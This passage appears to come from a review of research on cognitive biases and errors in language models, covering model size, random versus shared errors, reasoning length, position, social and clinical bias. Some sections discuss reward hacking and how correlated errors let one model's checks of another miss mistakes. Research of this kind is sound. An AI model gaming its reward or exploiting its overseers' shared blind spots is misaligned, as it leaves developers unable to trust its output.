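Increasing model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters reduced the share of biased answers by 26.7 percentage points. More than doubling the size again left the average unchanged, because decreases in anchoring and overattribution bias offset increases in framing and interpretation bias. Very small models may give biased answers because they misunderstand the question, so part of the early improvement could come from understanding the questions better.

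Performance on representativeness did not improve between the smallest and largest models. This category includes the question about the therapist and the electrician, where clothing is real evidence but using it counts as biased. A larger model might be better at recognising such evidence and lose points for using it. The lack of improvement could therefore reflect a bias that size doesn't remove, a flaw in the test, or both.

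The next table compares the increase from 32 to 72 billion parameters with newer releases and different tuning in the same study:

| Comparison | Main difference | Unbiased answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 32B and 72B | Size | 69.4% → 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | Newer release, same size | 73.5% → 74.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Newer generation, sizes undisclosed | 59.8% → 73.3% |
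| Qwen2.5 32B and a version tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers | Tuning | 69.4% → 78.0% |

Training a smaller model on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, improved the result more than doubling the number of parameters did. The same kind of tuning added 4.7 points at 14 billion parameters and 8.6 points at 32 billion, but made almost no difference at 7 billion. The 7-billion version started from a model specialised in mathematics, so that comparison is less exact. Still, size may matter partly because larger models can benefit more from good tuning.

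Knipper and colleagues' results also conflict with the idea that more advanced models always have more human-like preferences. On their prospect theory questions, which mostly concern gambles and losses, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave unbiased answers 38.0% of the time, compared with 73.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 80.6% for OpenAI's o4-mini. On framing questions, the share of unbiased answers was 31.8% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 67.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

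The different scoring rules may explain some of this. In Knipper and colleagues' example with 100 coins, a model gets credit for choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff. In the question with $1,000 and $2,000, it gets credit for making the same choice under two descriptions. A model could become better at calculating averages and still change its choice when the wording changes. Newer models may also have had more training on questions with checkable answers, which would reward calculation over agreement with human raters.

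The models in Bini and colleagues' study date from 2022 to 2024, and the newest models in Knipper and colleagues' study date from 2025. Jhang found weak anchoring in two models from 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is consistent with the improvement on belief questions. An anchoring test can't show whether such models still take the sure $1,500 under one description and gamble under the other.

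## Whether the errors that remain are random or systematic

Larger models make fewer mistakes on most tests, but the comparisons so far don't show how many of the remaining mistakes would go away if a user asked again. Researchers have studied this by asking one model the same question many times and by asking many different models. The results seem to conflict at first, because one model's errors on hard questions often vary from attempt to attempt, yet different models tend to make the same mistakes.

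### Repeated answers from one model

Hägele and colleagues ran the most detailed study of repeated answers to the same question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing bugs in real software, and answering questions about what a model would do in situations that matter for AI safety, such as when developers want to change its goals. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten prompts, each with different example questions, and collected three answers to each prompt.

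The usual formula for bias and variance applies to numbers, so multiple-choice answers need a different version. The simplest one to follow codes the chosen option as 1 and the others as 0, then adds up the squared differences from the right answer, coded the same way. Every wrong choice has an error of 2, because it is off by 1 on both the chosen option and the right one. The table shows two imaginary models that each get a four-option question right 40% of the time.

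| Wrong answers | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the same option (60%) | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Three options equally (20% each) | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. If two models are equally accurate, but one keeps choosing the same wrong option while the other's wrong answers vary, more of the first model's error is systematic. For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances for all questions and divide by the sum of the errors. Their main results use a logarithmic version of the formula, but they found similar patterns with the other versions they tried.

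The most consistent finding was that error-incoherence, the share of error that is random, rose with the length of the reasoning on every type of task. Length was measured by how long a model reasoned about a question on average, or by how many actions it took to fix a bug. Random error dominated on the questions with the longest reasoning. The rise was almost the same for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones were more accurate.

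Model size had a less uniform effect. Hägele and colleagues grouped general knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Accuracy improved with size, most quickly on the hardest questions. On easy questions, larger models' errors were more consistent. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models still had less random error on these questions. Their bias fell at about the same rate as on easier questions, but their variance fell much more slowly.

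Hägele and colleagues found a similar result in a controlled experiment. They trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Each network learned to predict the next step from the current position, then followed its own predictions. Larger networks made smaller errors overall, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. One likely reason is that small random errors accumulate over many steps unless something corrects them.

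Averaging is one such correction. In the o4-mini experiment by Hägele and colleagues, it reduced the variance but not the bias. For the second model in the table, averaging eight independent answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.09 but leave the squared bias at 0.48, so error-incoherence would fall from 60% to 16%. Even when most of the error in a single answer is random, averaging enough answers leaves mainly systematic error.

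### Objections to the study

Critics pointed out that a high share of random error does not show how large the bias is. A model whose errors are mostly random can still have more bias than a more accurate model whose errors are mostly systematic. Hägele and colleagues accept this point and state in their revised summary that they measure what errors look like, separately from how often they occur. One of them also acknowledged that the word "coherence" had caused confusion because it can suggest making few mistakes or pursuing a goal steadily.

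The critics also thought the first version of the summary exaggerated the effect of size. They noted that in most of the comparisons between language models, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. The researchers replied that more capable systems were more incoherent in two of their three settings. But one of those was the experiment with the imitated optimiser, and the other was a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. A survey of impressions is weak evidence about models' errors. In the revised summary, the researchers call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent", which fits the data better.

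A further objection is that models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain why errors are more random when reasoning is longer. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by splitting the answers to each question into a half with shorter reasoning and a half with longer reasoning. The longer half had higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. One critic replied that a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. The pattern would then come from the questions and would not show that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

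The study's other results also suggest that longer reasoning may not itself cause random errors. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, but it should have risen if length were the cause. Unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that the model is struggling with a question.

The study found that errors were more random on harder questions. Some readers thought this was trivial because models make more mistakes on harder questions, but the random share of the error doesn't have to rise with the number of mistakes. If a model's only wrong answer is one particular option, its error-incoherence equals its accuracy by the squared-error measure. It would be 90% on a question the model gets right 90% of the time, and 40% on a harder one it gets right 40% of the time. Errors would then become more systematic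 with difficulty, as on the Modus Tollens task, where large models consistently gave the same wrong answer. The opposite trend in this study is therefore informative, at least about these models and tests.

### Bias in the training target

Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can be biased because it misses its training target or because the target itself is wrong. The earlier model's estimates average 130 when the true value is 100. Suppose its training rewards an answer of 120, perhaps because the people rating the answers prefer high estimates. The model's average estimate is then 10 above its target, which is itself 20 above the true value.

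| Stage of training | Average estimate | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 130 | 900 | 400 | 1,300 | 31% |
| Better fit to the target | 124 | 576 | 100 | 676 | 15% |
| Perfect fit to the target | 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0% |

Better training reduces the total error until the model answers 120 every time. From then on, all the error comes from the target, so neither more training nor more attempts will help. A faulty target could therefore become the main source of error in very capable models. Better training can even increase the bias when the two sources of bias point in opposite directions. For example, if a weaker model's estimates averaged 105, bringing them to 120 would quadruple its bias.

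The study contains little evidence about errors caused by a faulty training target. Its tasks have well-defined right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that such a target played no meaningful role in them. That assumption is debatable, since pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. Either way, the results don't show that random errors would dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training goals and about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend.

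### Estimates that are consistently wrong

A larger experiment with weaker models found far more systematic error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all with reasoning mode off, on 529 Fermi problems. These problems require rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee the guests at a conference drink. The models gave 2.5 million answers, which cover such a wide range that the paper measures errors in powers of ten.

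The analysis separated each model's average error on a problem from the variation between its answers. For the median model, differences in average error from problem to problem accounted for about 91% of the variance in its errors. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If each model's answers had been scattered evenly around the truth, averaging would have reduced the typical error by 74% to 79%.

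A standard formula converts the correlation between answers into an equivalent number of independent answers. For n answers with an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 30 answers and a correlation of 0.906, the effective number of independent answers is 30/27.3 = 1.1, so asking one of these models 30 times is hardly better than asking it once.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million. People's estimates are also drawn towards the middle of a range. But this trend explained only 17% of the models' repeated errors, and the rest differed from problem to problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič also used problems with known answers to fit a simple correction, then applied it to other problems. It removed each model's overall tendency to guess too high, but not its errors on particular problems.

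Several differences could explain why this result differs so much from that of Hägele and colleagues. The models were mostly small and had reasoning mode off, and one of the two prompts told them to give the answer before the explanation, so their answers had little opportunity to diverge. The low randomness setting is not the main explanation, because when Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it for four of the models, the answers became about four times as spread out but the error of a ten-answer average changed by roughly 1% at most. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with reasoning models, so it is unclear how much of this systematic error would remain in them.

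### Errors that different models share

An error that one model makes every time would be less of a problem if other models didn't make it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It used 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. On Helm, each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual rate was 60%. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

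For a third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models each make 1,800 ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers compared some of these with ratings they made themselves. The differences from the human ratings were also strongly correlated across models, although judging a résumé is more subjective than answering a test question.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In the statistical model for Helm, expected agreement was 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies. It rose to 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, less than a shared company (7 points) or a shared architecture (8 points).

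Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each get 70% of four-option questions right, by chance they would both be right on 49% and give the same wrong answer on another 3%, so they would agree on 52%. If they instead agree on 76%, they exceed chance by 24 percentage points out of a possible 48, so their similarity is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a narrow preference for one answer counts differently from a strong one. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that similarity increased with accuracy, even when they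 compared only models from different developers.

### Tempting wrong answers

This increase could occur without models becoming more alike, because the questions that good models still get wrong may be the ones with the most tempting wrong answers. Suppose a test contains ordinary questions, on which models that err choose among three wrong options at random, and trick questions, on which 90% of wrong answers are the same option. When two models both get a question wrong, they will choose the same wrong option about 33% of the time on ordinary questions and 82% of the time on trick questions.

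If two weak models both fail 300 ordinary questions and 100 trick questions, they will give the same wrong answer on 45% of them. If two stronger models both fail 50 ordinary questions and 80 trick questions, they will give the same wrong answer on 63%. The stronger pair agrees more only because it has learned to answer most of the ordinary questions that the weak pair failed.

Some results fit this explanation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models on legal questions. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was attractive. But models can also agree for reasons unrelated to an option's content. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) changed the order of the options and found that some errors followed an option's letter, though most of this effect came from one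 very small model.

Other evidence suggests that tempting wrong answers don't fully explain why models share errors. Goel and colleagues found that models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, though a hard question doesn't always have one tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026) ran a better test in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question drew models to a particular wrong answer. They then asked whether pairs that write similarly share more errors than these estimates would predict. They measured this similarity by compressing the models' replies to unrelated chat prompts and checking whether two replies took up less space together than their length and characters would suggest.

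Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models that wrote more similarly shared more wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest (average absolute correlation 0.22), but it indicates that some shared errors depend on which two models are compared. A tendency common to all models can't explain that dependence. None of these studies shows where the errors come from, though similar training text and training on the outputs of the same models are both plausible sources.

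The cause of an error matters less to a user than its effect. If nearly every model tends to give the same wrong answer, the error is still systematic, and a vote among the models will usually select that answer.

### How both results can be true

Resampling one model shows how much its answers vary, but not whether other models make the same errors. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly 40% of the time, choose one tempting wrong option 40% of the time, and choose each of the other two wrong options 10% of the time. By the squared-error measure, 55% of each model's error is random, so someone who resampled only one of them would find its errors inconsistent. But when both are wrong, they agree (2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 50% of the time, compared with one-third if they picked among the wrong options at random.

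Kim and colleagues compared one answer from each model, so random variation also made the models look less alike than they were on average. In the example, both models have the same most common wrong answer, but their single answers agree only half the time.

In one experiment, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the errors of two answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from one model and 0.59 when they came from different models. By the formula above, 30 answers with a correlation of 0.59 are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Using different models therefore helps only slightly more than asking one model repeatedly. Combining five models of similar accuracy gave errors 6.6% smaller than averaging repeated answers from each one separately, but no smaller than averaging repeated answers from the best of the five.

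Shared errors also appear in more capable models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No method that selects one of the models' answers can get these problems right. But 17 is a small number, and models this strong can solve much harder problems, so some of the failures may be mistakes in the answer key or the grading.

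Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises one well-informed forecaster will usually surprise another. The human figures come from earlier research, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the questions.

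### What this means for one model checking another

Developers often use one model to check another's work, which helps only if the second model doesn't make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because the judge marked their wrong answers correct when it had given the same ones. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or model family as the judge.

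Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Even among equally accurate models, the graders gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

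Adding more judges doesn't necessarily remove systematic errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

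All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these errors, the models found a contradiction where most people didn't. Kohli calculates that item difficulty explains only 6.8% of the shortfall, but he measures difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and models may not find the same items difficult. Some of the errors may also be reasonable answers to ambiguous sentences, in which case the models made fewer mistakes but their answers were no more independent.

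Choosing a checker from a different family is a common precaution, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why it may achieve little. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models each have a 20% error rate on false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

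Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was almost the same (9.8% and 8.9%). With another type, this share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. When choosing a model to check another's answers, a more accurate model is often a better choice than a less closely related one.

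Discussion between models can also produce agreement without removing the error. Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of the same model see each other's estimates and revise their own twice. The typical spread within a group of five fell by 93%, but the copies' shared error hardly changed.

Diversity helps when developers choose the models carefully. Tieman and Markou selected groups of five models that wrote as differently from each other as possible. In these groups, a majority gave the same wrong answer on 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 in other equally capable groups.

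Some shared errors are detectable even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues present models with pairs of opposite claims, for example about which of two numbers is larger. If two models each accept both claims in a pair, they must share an error. The method can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A model that has learned to avoid contradictions will make most of its errors this way.

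## Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

If a chain of thought works like deliberation in dual-process theory, a longer one gives a model more chances to correct a biased first answer, so bias should shrink as reasoning gets longer. The resource-rational view implies the same for any bias that comes from limited computation.

### An experiment with reasoning budgets

Kraishan tested this prediction on seven models from four families, using the 30 paired scenarios, which cover six biases. Kraishan compared answers with and without reasoning in each family and limited the reasoning to a maximum of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

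A ceiling only limits how long a model may reason, so Kraishan also recorded how many tokens each model used. The averages show why this was necessary:

| Ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (reasoning version) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

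Claude stayed far below the higher ceilings, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when the ceiling was zero. GPT-5.1 accepts only a general effort level, and it did nearly the same amount of reasoning at all three positive ceilings. Its similar results across those ceilings therefore don't show that eight times as much reasoning makes no difference.

Reasoning can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, so Kraishan compared them with related models that don't reason. Those models have different weights, so the comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 isolate the effect of reasoning better.

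Reasoning did not reduce bias in any of the four model families. Absolute bias scores, which run from 0 to 1, were 0.031 higher on average with reasoning than without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .157, 95% CI −0.010 to +0.074), so reasoning may have made no difference, but a large average reduction on these scenarios is unlikely. Bias also didn't reliably fall as a model used more tokens.

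The signed scores, which are positive when an answer shifts in the same direction as people's answers do, varied greatly between biases:

| Bias | Average signed score | 95% confidence interval | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | Human in all seven models |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | Reversed in all seven |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | Reversed in all seven |
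| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | Reversed in all seven |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | Reversed in all seven |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | Reversed in six |

Only anchoring and framing passed a stricter test that allowed for the small number of items and for testing six biases at once.

Knipper and colleagues found that some reasoning models resisted framing better than others. Their scoring can't detect a reversed bias, so the reversed framing effect may explain this result. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have made models overcorrect for framing, but the experiment doesn't test this.

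The loss aversion scores complicate the overall comparison. Kraishan counts any nonzero score as bias, but a model that maximises its average winnings would score below zero on loss aversion. If reasoning helped models calculate payoffs, their measured bias could therefore rise. Loss aversion has by far the largest scores and accounts for about a third or more of the average absolute score, despite making up only a sixth of the scenarios. The signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 moved further from the human direction with more reasoning, which is equally consistent with improved payoff calculation and with overcorrection.

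The experiment used only five items per bias, and the reasoning was short. GPT-5.1 used 118 tokens, roughly a paragraph, and even the longest reasoning averaged only about 3,400 tokens per prompt. Claude averaged only 620 of the 8,192 tokens it could have used, perhaps because the scenarios didn't look suspicious enough to need more thought. The experiment is decent evidence that a little reasoning is not a general cure for bias, but it can't show what much longer reasoning would do.

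Kraishan also told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced the anchoring effect on all five items that tested it, but only by 0.015 on average (p = .057), or about a tenth of its size.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* describes tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. The simplest is to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange, with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities added to the prompt. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

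This seems to happen because the models try to use everything in the prompt. In their chains of thought, they often considered the simple answer but then went back to the irrelevant numbers. Trying to use everything is sensible for most exam questions, which rarely include irrelevant information.

Another version imitates famous puzzles. It mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution, although the answer is one. Adding irrelevant statements tended to improve accuracy on this task, especially for o3, probably because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

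These tests measure accuracy and don't show whether the errors are all in the same direction. A third task gives clearer evidence of a systematic shift. Models predicted students' grades from facts such as their study time, sleep and stress. Study time predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well.

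Examples largely fixed this problem by giving the model something to check its theories against. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their actual grades, Claude Opus 4's predictions kept following study time however long it reasoned.

Longer reasoning didn't lower accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. It also did little harm on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so reasoning length and model size seem to cause different failures. The new tasks were designed to find declines, so the results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy but not how often it does.

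### Whether length causes the errors

The study used two methods, which support different conclusions. In the first, the researchers assigned the amount of reasoning by giving each model a budget. In the second, they collected five answers to each question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length. Claude Opus 4 lost accuracy on the fruit question under both methods, so longer reasoning probably causes some of its errors. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell to 30% only under the second method.

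Long reasoning can be a sign that a question is difficult, as in the study by Hägele and colleagues. Suppose a model uses 500 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and uses 3,000 on hard ones and gets 60% right. Its long answers are 35 percentage points less accurate, but this would be true even if cutting them short made no difference. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but a model may still reason for longer because it made a mistake early on and its conclusions no longer fit together.

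Bias can make reasoning longer. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it reads a question, and tends to go over the problem repeatedly when its later reasoning conflicts with that guess. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) found that several models used more tokens on tasks that went against a common association than on tasks that matched it.

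A correlation can also make reasoning look more helpful than it is. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied estimates that decided whether a bet would send money to a good or a bad cause. For most models, longer reasoning was associated with less bias towards the good cause. But models also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate favoured the bad cause. They presumably kept some of those estimates, which would make the long answers look less biased even if the extra reasoning had no effect. The reasoning settings provide better evidence because the researchers chose them, and Claude models were less biased at higher settings.

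In tests of social bias, the length of a chain of thought only weakly predicts whether the answer is correct. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports correlations of −0.15 to −0.23 between length and correct answers on three benchmarks, so length accounts for only about 2% to 5% of the variation. In *BiasTrace* (2026), chains of thought labelled "overthinking" had about 2.5 times the odds of ending in a biased output as other chains, after accounting for length. Neither result shows that stopping the model earlier would have produced a better answer.

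Part of Kraishan's experiment has the same weakness. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 largely determined their own reasoning length, so a trend within either model is only a correlation. The experiment also switched reasoning on and off in Claude and GPT-5.1, which is a proper test of whether reasoning affects bias.

### The position of an option

Models sometimes prefer an option because of where it appears in a list. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured this by making twelve models choose between investments with a single token, without letting them reason first. One option might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Moving an option could change how strongly a model preferred it, but this changed the model's choice only when it was almost indifferent between the options.

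A standard formula for choice probabilities shows why. If the content of an option gives it an advantage of d over the alternative, and its position adds b, the model chooses it with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(d + b))

Suppose a good position adds 0.5 and a bad one subtracts 0.5. When the two options are equally good (d = 0), the model chooses a given option 62% of the time in the good position and 38% in the bad one. When the content strongly favours that option (d = 4), the figures are 99% and 97%. Position adds or subtracts the same amount in both cases, but it changes far fewer choices in the second.

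Reasoning could therefore make position matter less by producing stronger evidence for the right answer, without weakening the model's underlying preference for certain positions. This would explain why the results depend on the type of question. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models that judge which answer is best. The reasoning models tended to favour the last option, but position affected them much less on factual questions than on questions about which answer people prefer. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a specialised reasoning model, also favoured the last option, so reasoning probably does not cause this tendency.

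Reasoning also seems to help when models search a set of documents for an answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that a document's position affected performance less when the models reasoned. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a perfect score on the American law school admission test. A model that gets every question right can't be choosing wrong answers because of their position, although it might still favour a position when two options are equally good.

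### Social bias

Two studies of social bias reached apparently opposite conclusions. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave models lists of words to label. In one test, the model had to label each word about careers or family with a name such as "Ben" or "Julia". A score of 1 means every choice matched the stereotype, 0 means no overall tendency, and −1 means every choice went against it. The table shows average scores over 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs for each.

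| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

For Claude, this means stereotypical choices fell from about 79% to 59%, if both halves of the list contributed equally. The GPT comparison is less informative because it uses two different models, and Llama reasoned only because the researchers prompted it to. Switching Gemini's reasoning on and off, as the researchers did with Claude's, made no significant difference.

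Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words that have no social meaning. Words like "cause" usually appear near bad things and words like "restore" near good ones, although the models rated the two groups as about equally pleasant. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any model, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it helps some models apply values from their training, which discourages racial and gender stereotypes but probably doesn't cover associations with words like "cause".

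Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, tested individual decisions instead. They asked three 32-billion-parameter models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, would commit another crime, or would miss a credit card payment. They described each person twice, changing only the person's sex or race and any related pronouns. If a model answered "yes" to one description and "no" to the other, the pair counted as a flip.

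Switching on reasoning removed 620 flips and created 3,508, out of 41,404 pairs. The share of pairs with a flip rose from 1.7% to 8.6%, and it rose for every combination of model and task. Each decision that depends on someone's race or sex is unfair to that person, so the increase is a real drawback of reasoning in these models.

Most of the increase doesn't look like systematic bias, however. Among the new flips, the "yes" went to the male or White version 1,638 times and to the female or non-White version 1,870 times. Pan and colleagues also show that reasoning would create more flips than it removed even if it changed answers without regard to sex or race. Suppose the answers initially agree in 980 of 1,000 pairs and disagree in 20, and reasoning has a 5% chance of reversing each answer independently. The chance that exactly one answer in a pair changes is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. Reasoning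 would then create about 93 flips and remove about 2, because far more pairs agreed to begin with.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because the two answers in a real pair often change together. But it suggests that much of the effect is instability, in which a long chain of thought turns a small difference in wording into a different answer. A good test of this explanation would be to change a word with no social meaning and count how often the answer changes.

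A systematic bias can appear in one model's reasoning and not in another's. In 269 of QwQ-32B's 351 new flips on the reoffending task, the model predicted that the non-White version would reoffend and the White version would not. Qwen3-32B's new flips on the same task split almost evenly, 174 to 170.

The two studies also differ in how easy the bias is to notice. In one, the model attaches men's and women's names to career and family words, which looks like a test of stereotypes. In the other, the model reads a description of one defendant that mentions race once, and it never sees the other version. This resembles Stanovich and West's finding that ability helps people most when a task makes clear that their first response may be wrong. But the studies used different models, so how easy the bias is to notice may not explain their different results.

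### Clinical judgment

Medical questions have known answers, so researchers can measure accuracy and bias together. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* introduced BiasMedQA, which adds misleading remarks to questions from the American medical licensing exam. The remarks, which represent seven biases that affect doctors, lowered models' accuracy by 10% to 26%.

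*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning versions on the 1,273 cases in this benchmark. Reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.0 for Llama and 3.6 for Qwen3. Multiplying the odds by 4 would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to about 86%. But reasoning didn't consistently protect either model from the misleading remarks, and it made Llama more vulnerable to several kinds.

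These findings are compatible. For recency bias, in which a doctor gives too much weight to recent cases, the odds ratio for Llama was 0.5. If this figure multiplies the general gain of 4.0, as it appears to, the reasoning version still had twice the original's odds of being right (4.0 × 0.5 = 2) when the prompt contained such a remark. It would then lose more to the bias than the original did and still give better answers.

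Examples again reduced bias more than longer reasoning did. Showing the models examples of biased answers cut the odds of a biased response by 90% for Llama and 75% for Qwen3. A general instruction to avoid cognitive bias cut them by only 40% for both.

Gains were much larger in a study that changed more than the amount of reasoning. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated patients who believed a wrong diagnosis and emphasised whatever supported it. Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points across six models. When o1-mini, a reasoning model, read the conversation and made the final diagnosis, accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models.

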